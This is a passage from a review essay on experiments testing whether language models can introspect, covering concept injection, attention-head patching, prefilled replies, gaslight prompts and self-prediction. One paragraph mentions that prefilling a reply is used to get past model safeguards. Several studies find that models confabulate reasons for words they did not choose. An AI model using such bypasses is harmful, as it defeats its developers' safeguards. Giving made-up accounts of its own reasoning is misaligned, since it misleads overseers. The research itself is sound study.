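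Zou and colleagues used digits, letters and number words as labels, each in the usual order and in a shuffled order. Shuffling matters because a model might have learned to link the fourth item in a list with the label "3" or "D", even when a different label is beside it. The table gives averages over the six versions.

| | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
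| **Qwen3-4B** | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 66.0% | 87.8% |

A random choice among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The averages combine very different results. Gemma found the injection in 84.2% of trials with digits in order, but in only 39.0% with shuffled number words. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 26 of the 30 prompts with no injection, so its reports in that version are almost no evidence that an injection occurred.

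Zou and colleagues also chose favourable concepts. They searched the models' vocabularies for the 300 words whose vectors the model located best, then tested on 100 of them with new word lists. This is a reasonable way to get enough successes to study, but the scores are not representative of a typical concept.

Two controls test simpler explanations. The first tests whether any large enough disturbance would produce the same result. Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, in 180,000 trials per model. Accuracy fell to 0.8% in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and zero in Gemma. The models named a position about as often as they did with no injection, or less often, so they did not seem even to detect the random vectors.

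The other explanation is that the injection acts like changing a word. In Llama and Gemma the researchers injected at the first layer, where the activations are still close to the original tokens, so adding a "bread" vector to the word "explore" might work like the word "bread" appearing in the wrong list. Zou and colleagues therefore put the concept word into the list, with no injection. The models named its position in between 1% and 11% of trials, and did about equally well with a random word.

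### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the components that produce the answer. They swapped the outputs of selected attention heads between runs with and without an injection, always at the last position in the prompt, where the model's answer forms.

A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which Zou and colleagues call gate heads, mostly affects whether the model reports a change. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, mostly affect which position the model reports. The table shows how often the models answered "none" under different conditions.

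| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Injection, no swap** | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| **Injection, gate heads set to their normal outputs** | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| **The same, with router heads given outputs from an injected run** | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| **No injection** | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |

Returning the gate heads to normal nearly eliminates the injection's effect on whether the model reports anything. In the third row, which matters most for causal bypass, the router heads supply the location of an injection, but the model still usually answers "none". If the injected vector pushed the model directly towards a label, the location should have been enough to produce that label.

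The reverse swap also works, though less completely. Replacing the gate heads' outputs in a run without injection with their outputs from an injected run raised the share of answers that named a position from 10.6% to 41.8% in Qwen, from 37.2% to 69.3% in Llama and from 12.2% to 62.6% in Gemma.

To see which heads determine the reported position, Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. In another test, the researchers injected at one word but forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word. Qwen and Llama named that different word in 63% and 70% of trials, respectively, and the word with the injection in less than 4%. Gemma named the different word in 36% of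 trials and the word with the injection in 28%.

The researchers used an optimisation procedure to find the 32 heads with the largest effect on reporting, so part of the result for these gate heads was built in. But the same heads also affected reporting for concepts and words outside the search, and with labels other than the ordered digits used to choose them. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect.

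The gate heads also help to explain why the models locate some concepts better than others. An attention head compares a query from its current position with a key from each earlier position, and draws most from the positions where the two match. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys by only 8% to 22% more than concepts they located badly, but the changed keys matched the gate heads' queries 20% to 80% more strongly. Whether a report succeeds therefore depends on more than how much the concept changes the keys, which gives some support to the view that the models read the changed state.

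This still does not rule out every bypass. The experiment shows an intermediate step between the injection and the label, but the redirection test also shows how closely the label follows the router heads' attention. Zou and colleagues' two controls do not test whether the same heads would bias the model towards the altered word if the question were about something else.

### The circuit behind a yes-or-no answer

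Macar and colleagues had already found a two-stage mechanism in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, using Lindsey's original question. They analysed it with transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate a layer's computation and break it into features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text.

In Macar and colleagues' account, the model answers "no" by default. A set of gate features promotes "no" and is most active when there is no injection. An injected vector activates many other features, which they call evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. These suppress the gate features, so the model no longer defaults to "no". When the researchers returned 200 gate features to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the features their injected values in runs without an injection, the model claimed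 detection in up to 25.1% of those runs.

The word "gate" has nearly opposite meanings in the two papers. Macar and colleagues' gate features suppress a report until an injection switches them off, whereas Zou and colleagues' gate heads promote a report when they carry an injection's effects.

The papers also disagree about which model components matter. Macar and colleagues found that removing whole layers of attention heads made little difference. The other main component of each layer, the multilayer perceptron, did matter, and it processes each token position separately. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Zou and colleagues altered one word and asked about it later, and only attention heads can carry information from one position to another. In a design like Lindsey's, the vector is also present where the answer forms, so the information doesn't have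 to move between positions.

Macar and colleagues tested the simplest version of a direct push towards "yes", in which one direction in the activations promotes "yes" and the model "detects" any concept that points that way. If so, whenever subtracting concept B from concept A triggers detection, subtracting A from B should make "yes" less likely, because it gives the exact opposite vector. But among pairs of easily detected concepts, both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. Removing the 200 features most favourable to "yes" also had no meaningful effect on detection.

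So a single direction cannot explain everything, but a more complicated bypass could. Many of the gate features are active around negative answers in general, so an injection that suppresses them might make the model answer "yes" to other questions too. The push could be complicated without being specific to questions about injections, and only a control like Lindsey's can show that it is specific.

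Macar and colleagues also traced how detection arises in training, using OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage. The version trained only to predict text reported injections about as often without one as with one. After further training to imitate good answers, the model reported injections 11.5 percentage points more often without one than with one. False alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation).

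### How easy is the altered sentence to find?

Localisation appears earlier in training, which raises a doubt about how much it requires of a model. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own answers with those of a linear probe trained to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. The study used versions of OLMo 3 32B saved at different points in training. Each prompt had nine sentences, so chance accuracy was 11.1%. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation.

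| Training so far | Probe | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **8.4 billion tokens** | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| **Released base model** | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe could identify the altered sentence almost perfectly long before the model could report it. The probe even reached 37.2% accuracy on the untrained network, whose weights were still random. In a separate test with random networks, Rubin and colleagues left out the instructions and the question. With a very strong injection, a probe reading the activations right after the list of sentences found the altered one in 31.5% of trials. After another 256 tokens of unrelated text, it still succeeded in 21.5%.

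A random network has learned nothing, so the trace of the injection comes from the architecture, in which attention heads mix information from earlier positions into later ones. A large vector injected into one sentence affects everything after it, and the effect depends on which sentence was altered. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at localisation by using a shallow signal, without any general ability to inspect its own computation. A model that finds an altered sentence may still be unable to report why it recommended a product or how confident it is in a date.

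This limits how far the result generalises, but a report can still be grounded in a state that is easy to read. In a sense it must be, since the model cannot report what is not available to it. The probe's success also does not show that the model uses the same signal, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether it does.

The early gap between probe and model is also less striking than it looks. At 8.4 billion tokens, OLMo had been trained on well under 1% of its training text, and a model at that stage might do badly on any question about a list of sentences. The probe was also trained on 288 labelled examples in each round of testing, while the model was given none. The later comparison, using the released model, is fairer to the model, and the size of the gap depends on the injection layer. With the injection at layer 6, the probe scored 83.1% and the model 37.7%.

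At that layer, Rubin and colleagues' model found 42.8% of concept vectors and 32.6% of random ones. This is hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' conclusion that models locate concepts but not random disturbances. The designs differ in ways that could matter. Rubin and colleagues altered every word of a sentence instead of a single word, and they did not allow the answer "none", so their model had to guess even when the signal was faint. The claim that models respond only to meaningful injections seems sound for Zou and colleagues' task but doubtful beyond it. The next section considers whether detection amounts to noticing that something is odd, whatever its source.

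### Training on interventions

Rivera and Africa, cited by Macar and colleagues, trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name up to 71.2% of concepts absent from the training, without false alarms. Hahami and colleagues worry that such training may teach shortcuts. A model rewarded for saying "yes" after an injection can use any effect of the injection to do so, including one that has little to do with the state it describes.

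*Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses shortcuts of this kind. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, models can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other information correlated with it, and training on interventions reduces this reliance.

An example shows why this might work. Suppose a researcher trains a model to report how active a pattern for cheerfulness is. In ordinary text, the pattern is strong when the text contains cheerful words, so the model could learn to score well by counting those words without using the pattern. If the researcher instead sets the pattern's strength at random, it will sometimes be strong in a gloomy text and weak in a cheerful one. Counting words then no longer predicts the right answer, so training favours reports that follow the pattern itself.

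Including injections in the training helps only if they vary the reported state separately from whatever normally accompanies it. If the injections always changed the state together with a second signal, a model could learn to report from that signal, and its reports would still bypass the state.

### Comparing a decision with the report on it

Training, like injection, is open to bypass. When researchers train a preference into a model, the training may produce both a preference that guides the model's choices and a separately stored description of that preference. The description could be perfectly accurate, but it would not depend on the preference while the model was answering.

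Atkinson and colleagues' experiment with fictitious characters, introduced earlier, offers a way to test whether a model's report comes from a preference itself or from a separate stored description of it. If the model uses a separate description, different parts of the network should drive its choices and its reports. If the report comes from the preference itself, the same parts should drive both.

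Atkinson and colleagues started from the model at the two stages of training described in the first section, one with poor self-reports and one with good ones. For each new character, they trained a small adapter on top of each stage, using identical data. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported well. They then estimated how much each part of each adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. They used attribution patching, which approximates the effects of many individual interventions at once by gradually turning the adapter up from zero to full strength and tracing the change in the output back to the adapter's parts.

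The two sets of contributions overlapped more in the models that reported well. In those models, choices and reports both relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the models that reported badly, reports still relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49. A preference stored that late may become available only after the model has put its report together.

Because attribution patching only estimates causal effects, Atkinson and colleagues checked it with direct interventions. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched off all but the highest-ranked, and tested the model on the other task. Models with good reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

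The researchers also changed where a model could store its preferences. Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences accurately when training changed all 40 of its layers, but its reports were much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. This is better evidence about cause than the comparison of pairs. In those pairs, every good reporter was built on the later stage of training and every bad one on the earlier stage, so some other difference between the stages might have produced the overlap.

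This method has one advantage over the others in this section, which is that no one has to understand the report, or even read it. But it cannot yet show that a particular model's reports depend on its preferences. Overlap varied widely among the models that reported well, and some had no more overlap than the models that reported badly. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences accurately through a process that does not depend on them.

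## Can a model tell its own thoughts and words from text supplied to it?

Injecting a concept changes a model's activations directly, but the model may not be able to tell this apart from text in its prompt. The vector for "bread" comes from the model's own activations on a request about bread, so injecting it might work much like adding the word to the prompt. In that case, a model that reported a thought about bread would be misreading its text. Lindsey ran two experiments on this problem with Claude models. Other researchers later asked open models directly whether someone had changed their activations or their prompt.

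### Copying a sentence with a concept injected over it

In the first experiment, the model read a short sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", at every token of that sentence. In one run, Lindsey told the model to repeat the sentence. In a separate run with the same injection, Lindsey told it to say what word it thought about when it read the sentence. Both prompts included the words "Answer immediately."

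A copy was correct only if it contained the exact sentence, ignoring capitalization. To score the "thought", another Claude model read the answer and picked the most closely related word from a list of ten, which included the injected word. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentence and concept, and counted a pair as a success only if the model got both answers right.

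At moderate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could do both. Since it could still repeat the sentence, the injection doesn't simply overwrite the text. The best layer was again about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4.1 and its predecessor, Opus 4, scored highest, and all the Claude models in the experiment scored well above chance.

Part of this result follows from how the model is built. An injection two-thirds of the way through the layers doesn't change the earlier layers, so attention heads there can still retrieve the original words. Lindsey suggests that a request to copy the line may activate those heads, while a request for the model's "thoughts" activates others in later layers. Lindsey doesn't find the separation very surprising, because earlier research had already found abstract representations in the middle and late layers. It is more notable that the wording of the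 request determines which kind of information the model retrieves. Even this is fragile, since the Opus models did much worse without "Answer immediately". Lindsey takes the result as proof that the ability exists, not that it is general.

The model never had to judge where any information came from, because the question specified which kind to give. It may also have named "bread" only because the vector made that word more likely, which is the causal bypass described in the previous section. A harder test would show the model the word "bread" and ask whether that word had appeared in the sentence.

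### Disowning a scripted word

The second experiment comes closer to judging where text came from, because the model had to say whether a word in its reply was its own. Developers can write part of a Claude model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Some people use prefilling to get past a model's safeguards, for example by making it appear to have agreed to a request it would normally refuse. Anthropic trains its models to resist such tactics, and they are reasonably good at noticing when a reply is out of character.

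Lindsey again gave the models a sentence and asked what word they thought about, but this time scripted a random word as their answer, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the same text, including the scripted answer, but injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes claimed to have meant it.

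The experiment tests two explanations of how a model recognises a word that it did not choose. The model might reread the sentence, work out afresh what it would have said, and find that "bread" is an unlikely answer. Anyone with the transcript could do something similar. Or the model might consult activations from before the scripted word, which already contained a prediction of its reply. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's "intention". Changing those earlier activations should make no difference if the model used only the text, but if it consulted its intention, inserting a representation of "bread" into them should make the model treat "bread" as its own word.

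As a control, Lindsey injected vectors for random other words to test whether any injection would make the model accept the scripted answer. The matching vector reduced denials more than these did. Lindsey also measured how well the model could still copy the sentence, to check that the injection had not changed what it read.

In the most informative control, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector after the scripted word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say that word. This did not have a similar effect. If the vector merely made the model favour anything about bread, it should have worked at least as well here, because it was injected close to the answer. The timing suggests that the model compares the scripted word with something it computed earlier. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads, called concordance heads, may make this comparison.

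But the "something" need not be an intention. The injection altered the activations on the words of the sentence, and a model that worked out its answer afresh would probably read those same activations. If they now suggested bread, the model would conclude that "bread" was a natural answer, even if it had stored no record of what it planned to say. The model's ability to copy the sentence does not rule this out, because the exact words can survive in early layers while their meaning changes in later ones. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between the two explanations, since a model can consult anything from the raw words to a late prediction of its reply. The result rules out the possibility that the model consults only the raw words. Injecting only at the last token before the reply, where the model computes its first word, would better test whether it consults an intention.

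The results at different layers also fit the intention account poorly. In this experiment, injecting slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1 worked best, and injecting two-thirds of the way through did not work. But in the sentence-copying experiment, the later injection was best at getting the model to name the concept. If the model checked what it had been about to say, an injection that changes what it says should be especially likely to fool it. Lindsey takes the mismatch as evidence that the two tasks use different mechanisms.

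When the model claimed the word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. In one example, the reason was plausible enough for the model to assert it confidently. In another, the model began to explain how it had arrived at "bread", recognised the explanation as bizarre, and retracted its claim. Lindsey did not count such retractions as denials, so the measured effect includes some claims the model retracted.

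The model's claim to have meant "bread" depends on an internal state, since the model makes the claim more often when that state is present. The claim may even be partly right, if the injection would have led the model to say "bread" without a script. But a researcher chose the word, and the model's explanation is unreliable because it leaves out the actual cause, which is the injection.

The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree.

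### An injected thought or an obsessive prompt?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked the model directly about source. They started from a gap in Lindsey's original detection experiment. It had only normal trials and injection trials, so "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A model that could sense only that its state was unusual would score as well as one that could sense that its activations had been altered.

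To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but made the prompt strange. These "gaslight" trials opened with more than a dozen lines about the model's supposed obsession with a concept, such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" and "The key to happiness is sushi." The usual description of the injection experiment followed. They used 32 concepts, including sushi, malice and Zurich.

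In one version of the test, the model could answer only that a thought had or had not been injected. In the other, the researchers told the model that a third of trials involved an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither, and asked it which kind of trial it was in. They tried different injection layers and strengths and reported each model's best result. The table shows how the models answered.

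| | Two options | Three options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | Few false alarms on normal trials and a substantial detection rate, but it also labelled obsessive prompts as injections | Close to guessing, with a strong tendency to answer "injection" |
| **Qwen3-32B** | Same pattern as Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly answered "neither" and did not separate the two kinds of change |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | Largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern | Did not reliably separate the two kinds of change |
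| **Llama 3.1 8B** | Few false alarms and some detection, but a less clear effect than in the 70B model | Guessed on both kinds of change |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | Almost never reported an injection | Also failed |

The prompt's wording affected the answers. With a second version of the three-option prompt, Llama 3.1 70B favoured "injection" less strongly, but it attributed real injections to the prompt about as often as to a change in its activations. Detection also varied widely between concepts. Whenever a model reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, it failed with three options under the same wording.

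Singh and colleagues find the models' reports consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity. They also note that if the two-option score measured introspection, Llama 3.1 70B would be substantially more introspective than Opus 4.1, the Claude model Lindsey tested, which would be surprising because Llama is more than a year older. They conclude that success with two options cannot establish introspection, but not that the models lack it.

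A simpler explanation for the two-option result, which has little to do with anomalies, is that claiming an injection was the easiest way for the model to obey its prompt. The obsessive prompt ordered it to mention sushi in every response, and the instructions invited it to name a concept only if it reported an injection. Lindsey had tried to avoid a similar problem by letting the model talk about any concept when it detected nothing. The three-option version is better in this respect because the model could name the concept whether it attributed it to the prompt or to an injection.

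On gaslight trials with three options, the model did not need to inspect its activations, because the lines about sushi were in the prompt. A model that had read them and understood the options should have answered "prompt manipulation", so some of the failure may come from difficulty with the task. Qwen3-32B, for example, detected injections when it had two options but mostly answered "neither" when it had three.

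The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. In both versions, Llama 3.1 70B did best with an injection at layer 2 of 80, where activations are still close to the original words. Lindsey found the clearest separation between "thoughts" and text much later in the network. A fairer comparison would also report how well models separate the two sources for injections at later layers, even if they detect fewer of them.

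Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts probably produce activations similar to those an injection produces, so it is unclear whether any model could always tell the two apart. Mishra and colleagues' theorem does not settle this, because it rules out only exact matches.

### Is noticing an anomaly a kind of introspection?

Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection could be the first step in introspection rather than an alternative to it. They adopt Lindsey's four criteria, under which noticing a change can be introspective if the change is internal, the report depends on it, and the model does not translate it directly into an answer. For the last condition, they rely on their gate-head experiment, in which models usually answered "none" even when other heads supplied the location of an injection.

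Lindsey had also suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, in which the model detects that its activations differ from those expected in the context. The disagreement is thus less about the mechanism than about what would make it introspective. Singh and colleagues require second-order computation, in which the model represents its own representations. As an example that fails this requirement, they describe a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds a threshold. The rule's output could be accurate and would depend on the state, but the rule would not monitor the state as such.

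In Zou and colleagues' task, the models did not detect random vectors that were as long as the concept vectors, so this particular rule does not explain detection there. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to what a researcher injects, not just to the presence of a change. However, a rule that measured length only in certain directions would also ignore most random vectors, and it would be no more introspective by Singh and colleagues' standard.

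Zou and colleagues are right that a report such as "something unusual is happening in my processing" can be introspective even if the model doesn't know the cause. Their argument gives less support to the report "a researcher injected a thought", which is what the models were asked about. Llama 3.1 70B made that claim on trials in which nobody had changed its activations. So its claim depended at most on something being unusual, not on the injection it described.

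It is also unclear whether the models use one detector for both kinds of trial. They might notice an injection through its effect on their activations and notice the sushi prompt by reading it. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injections in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for another purpose. If that purpose was to spot content that does not fit its surroundings, such content would always have been text in training, so the detector should respond to strange prompts too, as Singh and colleagues' explanation requires. Researchers could check by running the gaslight trials on Zou and colleagues' models and testing whether the same gate heads control the answers.

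Neither group's results can answer the question for the other group's models. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude model because Anthropic does not give outsiders access to its activations. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies. It located the altered word far more often than chance in Zou and colleagues' task, but in the three-way test it could only guess whether a change came from the prompt or an injection. These findings are compatible because a model can locate a disturbance without identifying its cause. The tasks also differ in where the injection occurs and how the model must answer.

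Zou and colleagues ran a control that put the concept word itself into the list, but this does not fill the gap, because an ordinary word in a list of unrelated words is hardly an anomaly. They did not test anything like an instruction to be obsessed with sushi, which is much stranger.

### How people judge where a thought came from

Psychologists call the corresponding human ability source monitoring. It includes judging whether a memory came from perception or imagination, which Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called reality monitoring in 1981. On their account, people infer a memory's source from its qualities, since memories carry no label recording their origin. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the mental effort that produced them. The inference can go wrong,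 for example when someone has imagined an event vividly.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In a 1910 experiment, the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to picture objects, such as a banana, while looking at a screen. Without telling them, Perky projected faint images of the objects onto the screen. The participants thought they were imagining these images. They had some access to what they were experiencing, even though they were wrong about where it came from.

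By the same reasoning, a model that mistakes the effect of a prompt for an injection might still be monitoring its own state. Singh and colleagues accept this, writing that a genuine monitor could represent what is in its states without detecting where those contents came from. They also distinguish source monitoring from second-order computation.

The prefill experiment is closer to what people do than the three-way test is. A model that says whether it meant to say "bread" is separating its own contribution from someone else's, as people do when they try to remember who made a remark. In the three-way test, both the injection and the obsessive prompt come from the researcher, and the model has to say which one the researcher used. People have a lifetime of practice at telling what they saw from what they imagined, but nothing in a model's ordinary training requires it to tell a strange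 prompt from an injected vector. Singh and colleagues expect that researchers could train models to do this. Such a model might learn to recognise some signature of injected vectors and then name the source correctly without monitoring its own states in the sense they require.

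## Could an observer who sees only the text give the same report?

The experiments so far changed the model's state or its prompt and checked whether the report changed too. Researchers can also leave both alone and have another model, or a simple classifier, report on the first model from the same text. If this observer is as accurate as the model itself, the model's report need not draw on anything private. If the model is more accurate than an observer with comparable resources, it has privileged access to whatever it is reporting.

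The term comes from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. A hungry person can usually tell they are hungry without studying their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from what the person says and does.

Nisbett and Wilson used outside observers in their 1977 work on human introspection. Participants studied words that sometimes influenced their later answers, then guessed which words had done so. Outsiders made much the same guesses, and neither group's guesses matched the words that had an effect. Because both groups were inaccurate, their similar performance shows only that neither could tell which words mattered. If both had been accurate, it would have shown that public evidence was enough to identify those words.

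The comparison also depends on how much help the observer gets. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* allows the observer the same amount of training and computation as the model, plus access to the model's inputs and outputs. Other researchers set different limits, and several disagreements in this literature result from those differences.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. In a typical question, the researchers asked a model for the second character of the response it would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". They asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the question and just complete the sentence. They did not let the models write out any reasoning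 first.

Without special training, the models did about as well as always giving the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts that were not in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The observer was a second model trained on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024.

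| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the result can't be due to one of them being better at prediction in general. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

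Self-prediction also captured how likely a model was to give different answers, even though the training examples recorded only its answer at temperature zero. On one task, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted probabilities and its actual behaviour from 23.0 to 8.7. The gap was 21.3 for other models trained on Llama's behaviour.

In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

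Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer, then extracting the property it was asked about, such as a particular character in the answer. Another model cannot do the same because it lacks the first model's weights. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but they point out that it requires no second-order computation, because the model reads the character off its own answer without representing how it arrived at that answer.

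The ability did not extend to long responses, such as film reviews, where models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Learning to predict themselves also did not improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

### Comparing a model with its near-twins

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and in many other ways, which complicates the comparison. A model's answers about its own behaviour may fit that behaviour better than another model's answers would, simply because the same training produced both the behaviour and the answers. This could happen even if the model never uses information about its internal state to answer.

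Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by including nearly identical models. Some of their 21 open models, which had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, differed only in the random seed used in training. If a model can introspect, its reports should match its own state better than that of a nearly identical model.

The reports concerned grammar. Song and colleagues took pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other differed slightly and was not. They measured a model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

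direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers then measured the model's reported preference by asking questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies. They used eight wordings and, where a question showed both sentences, reversed their order to cancel out any bias towards either position. They tested for introspection on 294 of the 1,048 sentence pairs, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed.

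The models did well by both measures, so they evidently understood the questions. But the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One model's reports predicted another model's direct preferences better when the two models were more alike, and being the same model had no detectable effect beyond that similarity. A model's reports did not fit its own probabilities significantly better than those of a near-twin or even another model from the same family. Song and colleagues also found no privileged access in a second experiment on word prediction.

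Song and colleagues' result doesn't contradict that of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly until they were trained to predict their own behaviour. Song and colleagues tested models without such training. Their control also makes an advantage harder to detect. Near-twins have similar preferences, so a model's reports can't match its own preferences much better than its twin's, and the test could easily miss a small difference.

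*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports the opposite result for models not specifically trained to predict themselves. On a benchmark meant to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer, frontier models had privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways. This ability emerged from ordinary training. It did not transfer easily between tasks, so a model could have privileged access to some of its tendencies but none to its grammatical preferences.

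### The temperature test and the cost of observing

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Hu, Mahowald and Harvey Lederman respond to Comșa and Shanahan's claim that a model can introspect on its temperature. The four researchers had models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature had been high or low. They also gave the prompt and sentence to a different model and asked it to make the same judgment.

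The models judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than outside models did, and neither did better than chance. They based their reports on the style of the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that asking for a "crazy" sentence led to reports of a high temperature, while asking for a "factual" one generally led to reports of a low temperature.

This tie is weaker evidence than a tie at high accuracy would be, because both sets of guesses were poor. Temperature is also an odd thing to ask a model about. The software applies it after the forward pass, so it affects the activations only through the words already chosen. A model could still have an advantage by comparing those words with the probabilities it would have given them. The experiment suggests that the models did not make this comparison, or did not make it well.

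*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* uses the result to argue for a stricter definition of introspection. It defines introspection as a process that gives a model information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could get it by any process that uses equal or less computation. Without the limit on computation, no model could have an advantage, because an outsider with the model's weights and enough time could recompute every activation.

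The definition is less clear about what "available to a third party" covers. Anyone who can query Llama can give it the unfinished sentence, read the second character of its response and be right nearly every time. This takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the character, which it gets right about half the time. If a third party is allowed to do this, Binder and colleagues' models do not introspect, yet the paper that proposes the definition cites their work as evidence of privileged self-access. The citation makes sense only if the third party cannot run the model. Singh and colleagues, however, read the definition as allowing the third party to sample the model's choices.

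### A biofeedback task for language models

In biofeedback, people watch a live readout of a bodily signal, such as their heart rate, and learn to control it. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. According to Singh and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, the model reads short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels, and then has to label a new statement. The labels come from the model's own activations, so Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that the model can monitor those activations.

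They computed the labels in two ways. In the first, they trained a probe to tell from the activations whether a statement described an ethical violation. The probe defines a direction in the activations, and they divided the statements into a high group and a low group by how far each statement's activations lay along it. In the second, they again divided the statements into two groups, but used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most across statements.

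A model could learn the labels without monitoring its activations. If most statements labeled high describe cruel acts, the examples teach the model to label cruelty, which it can do by reading the statements.

To remove that shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe defined an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to ethics. A model that could read its own activations might still have learned the labels this probe produced. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B had scored well above chance on the original labels, but on the new ones their accuracy fell close to that of always giving the more common label.

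A reviewer questioned this control because the researchers had trained the probe on 900 statements, fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations. Many different directions would therefore have fitted the labels equally well. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with more statements on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that accepts very long prompts, and got the same result.

The models' failure removes the reason for thinking that their original success came from monitoring. It doesn't prove that they can't read their activations at all, because an arbitrary direction may play little part in their processing, and a few hundred examples may be too few to learn it.

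To test whether an outside observer could predict the principal-component labels, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the average of the vectors that represent a statement's tokens before the first layer. These classifiers have information about which tokens occur, but not about their order or anything the model computes from them. Given the same number of examples as the model, from 100 to 400, the classifiers matched or beat it.

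Ji-An and colleagues had also found that models could raise or lower these scores on request, which looks like control over an internal state. Singh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A model that has inferred that one label goes with unethical acts can write about an unethical act, and writing about it will shift the model's activations accordingly.

### Belief dominance

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and its prompt. One of their prompts cites an anonymous Reddit post for the claim that Toko Yasuda plays the piano, then asks which instrument Yasuda plays. The correct answer, which the model learned in training, is the guitar.

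Their measure of how strongly the model "believes" each answer is called belief dominance. They record the activations at every layer as the model generates its answer. They then insert each recorded activation into an unrelated prompt, "Sure, I will tell you about x", in place of x, and let the model continue. If the continuation mentions the piano, that activation counts towards "piano". The formula, as Singh and colleagues give it, is

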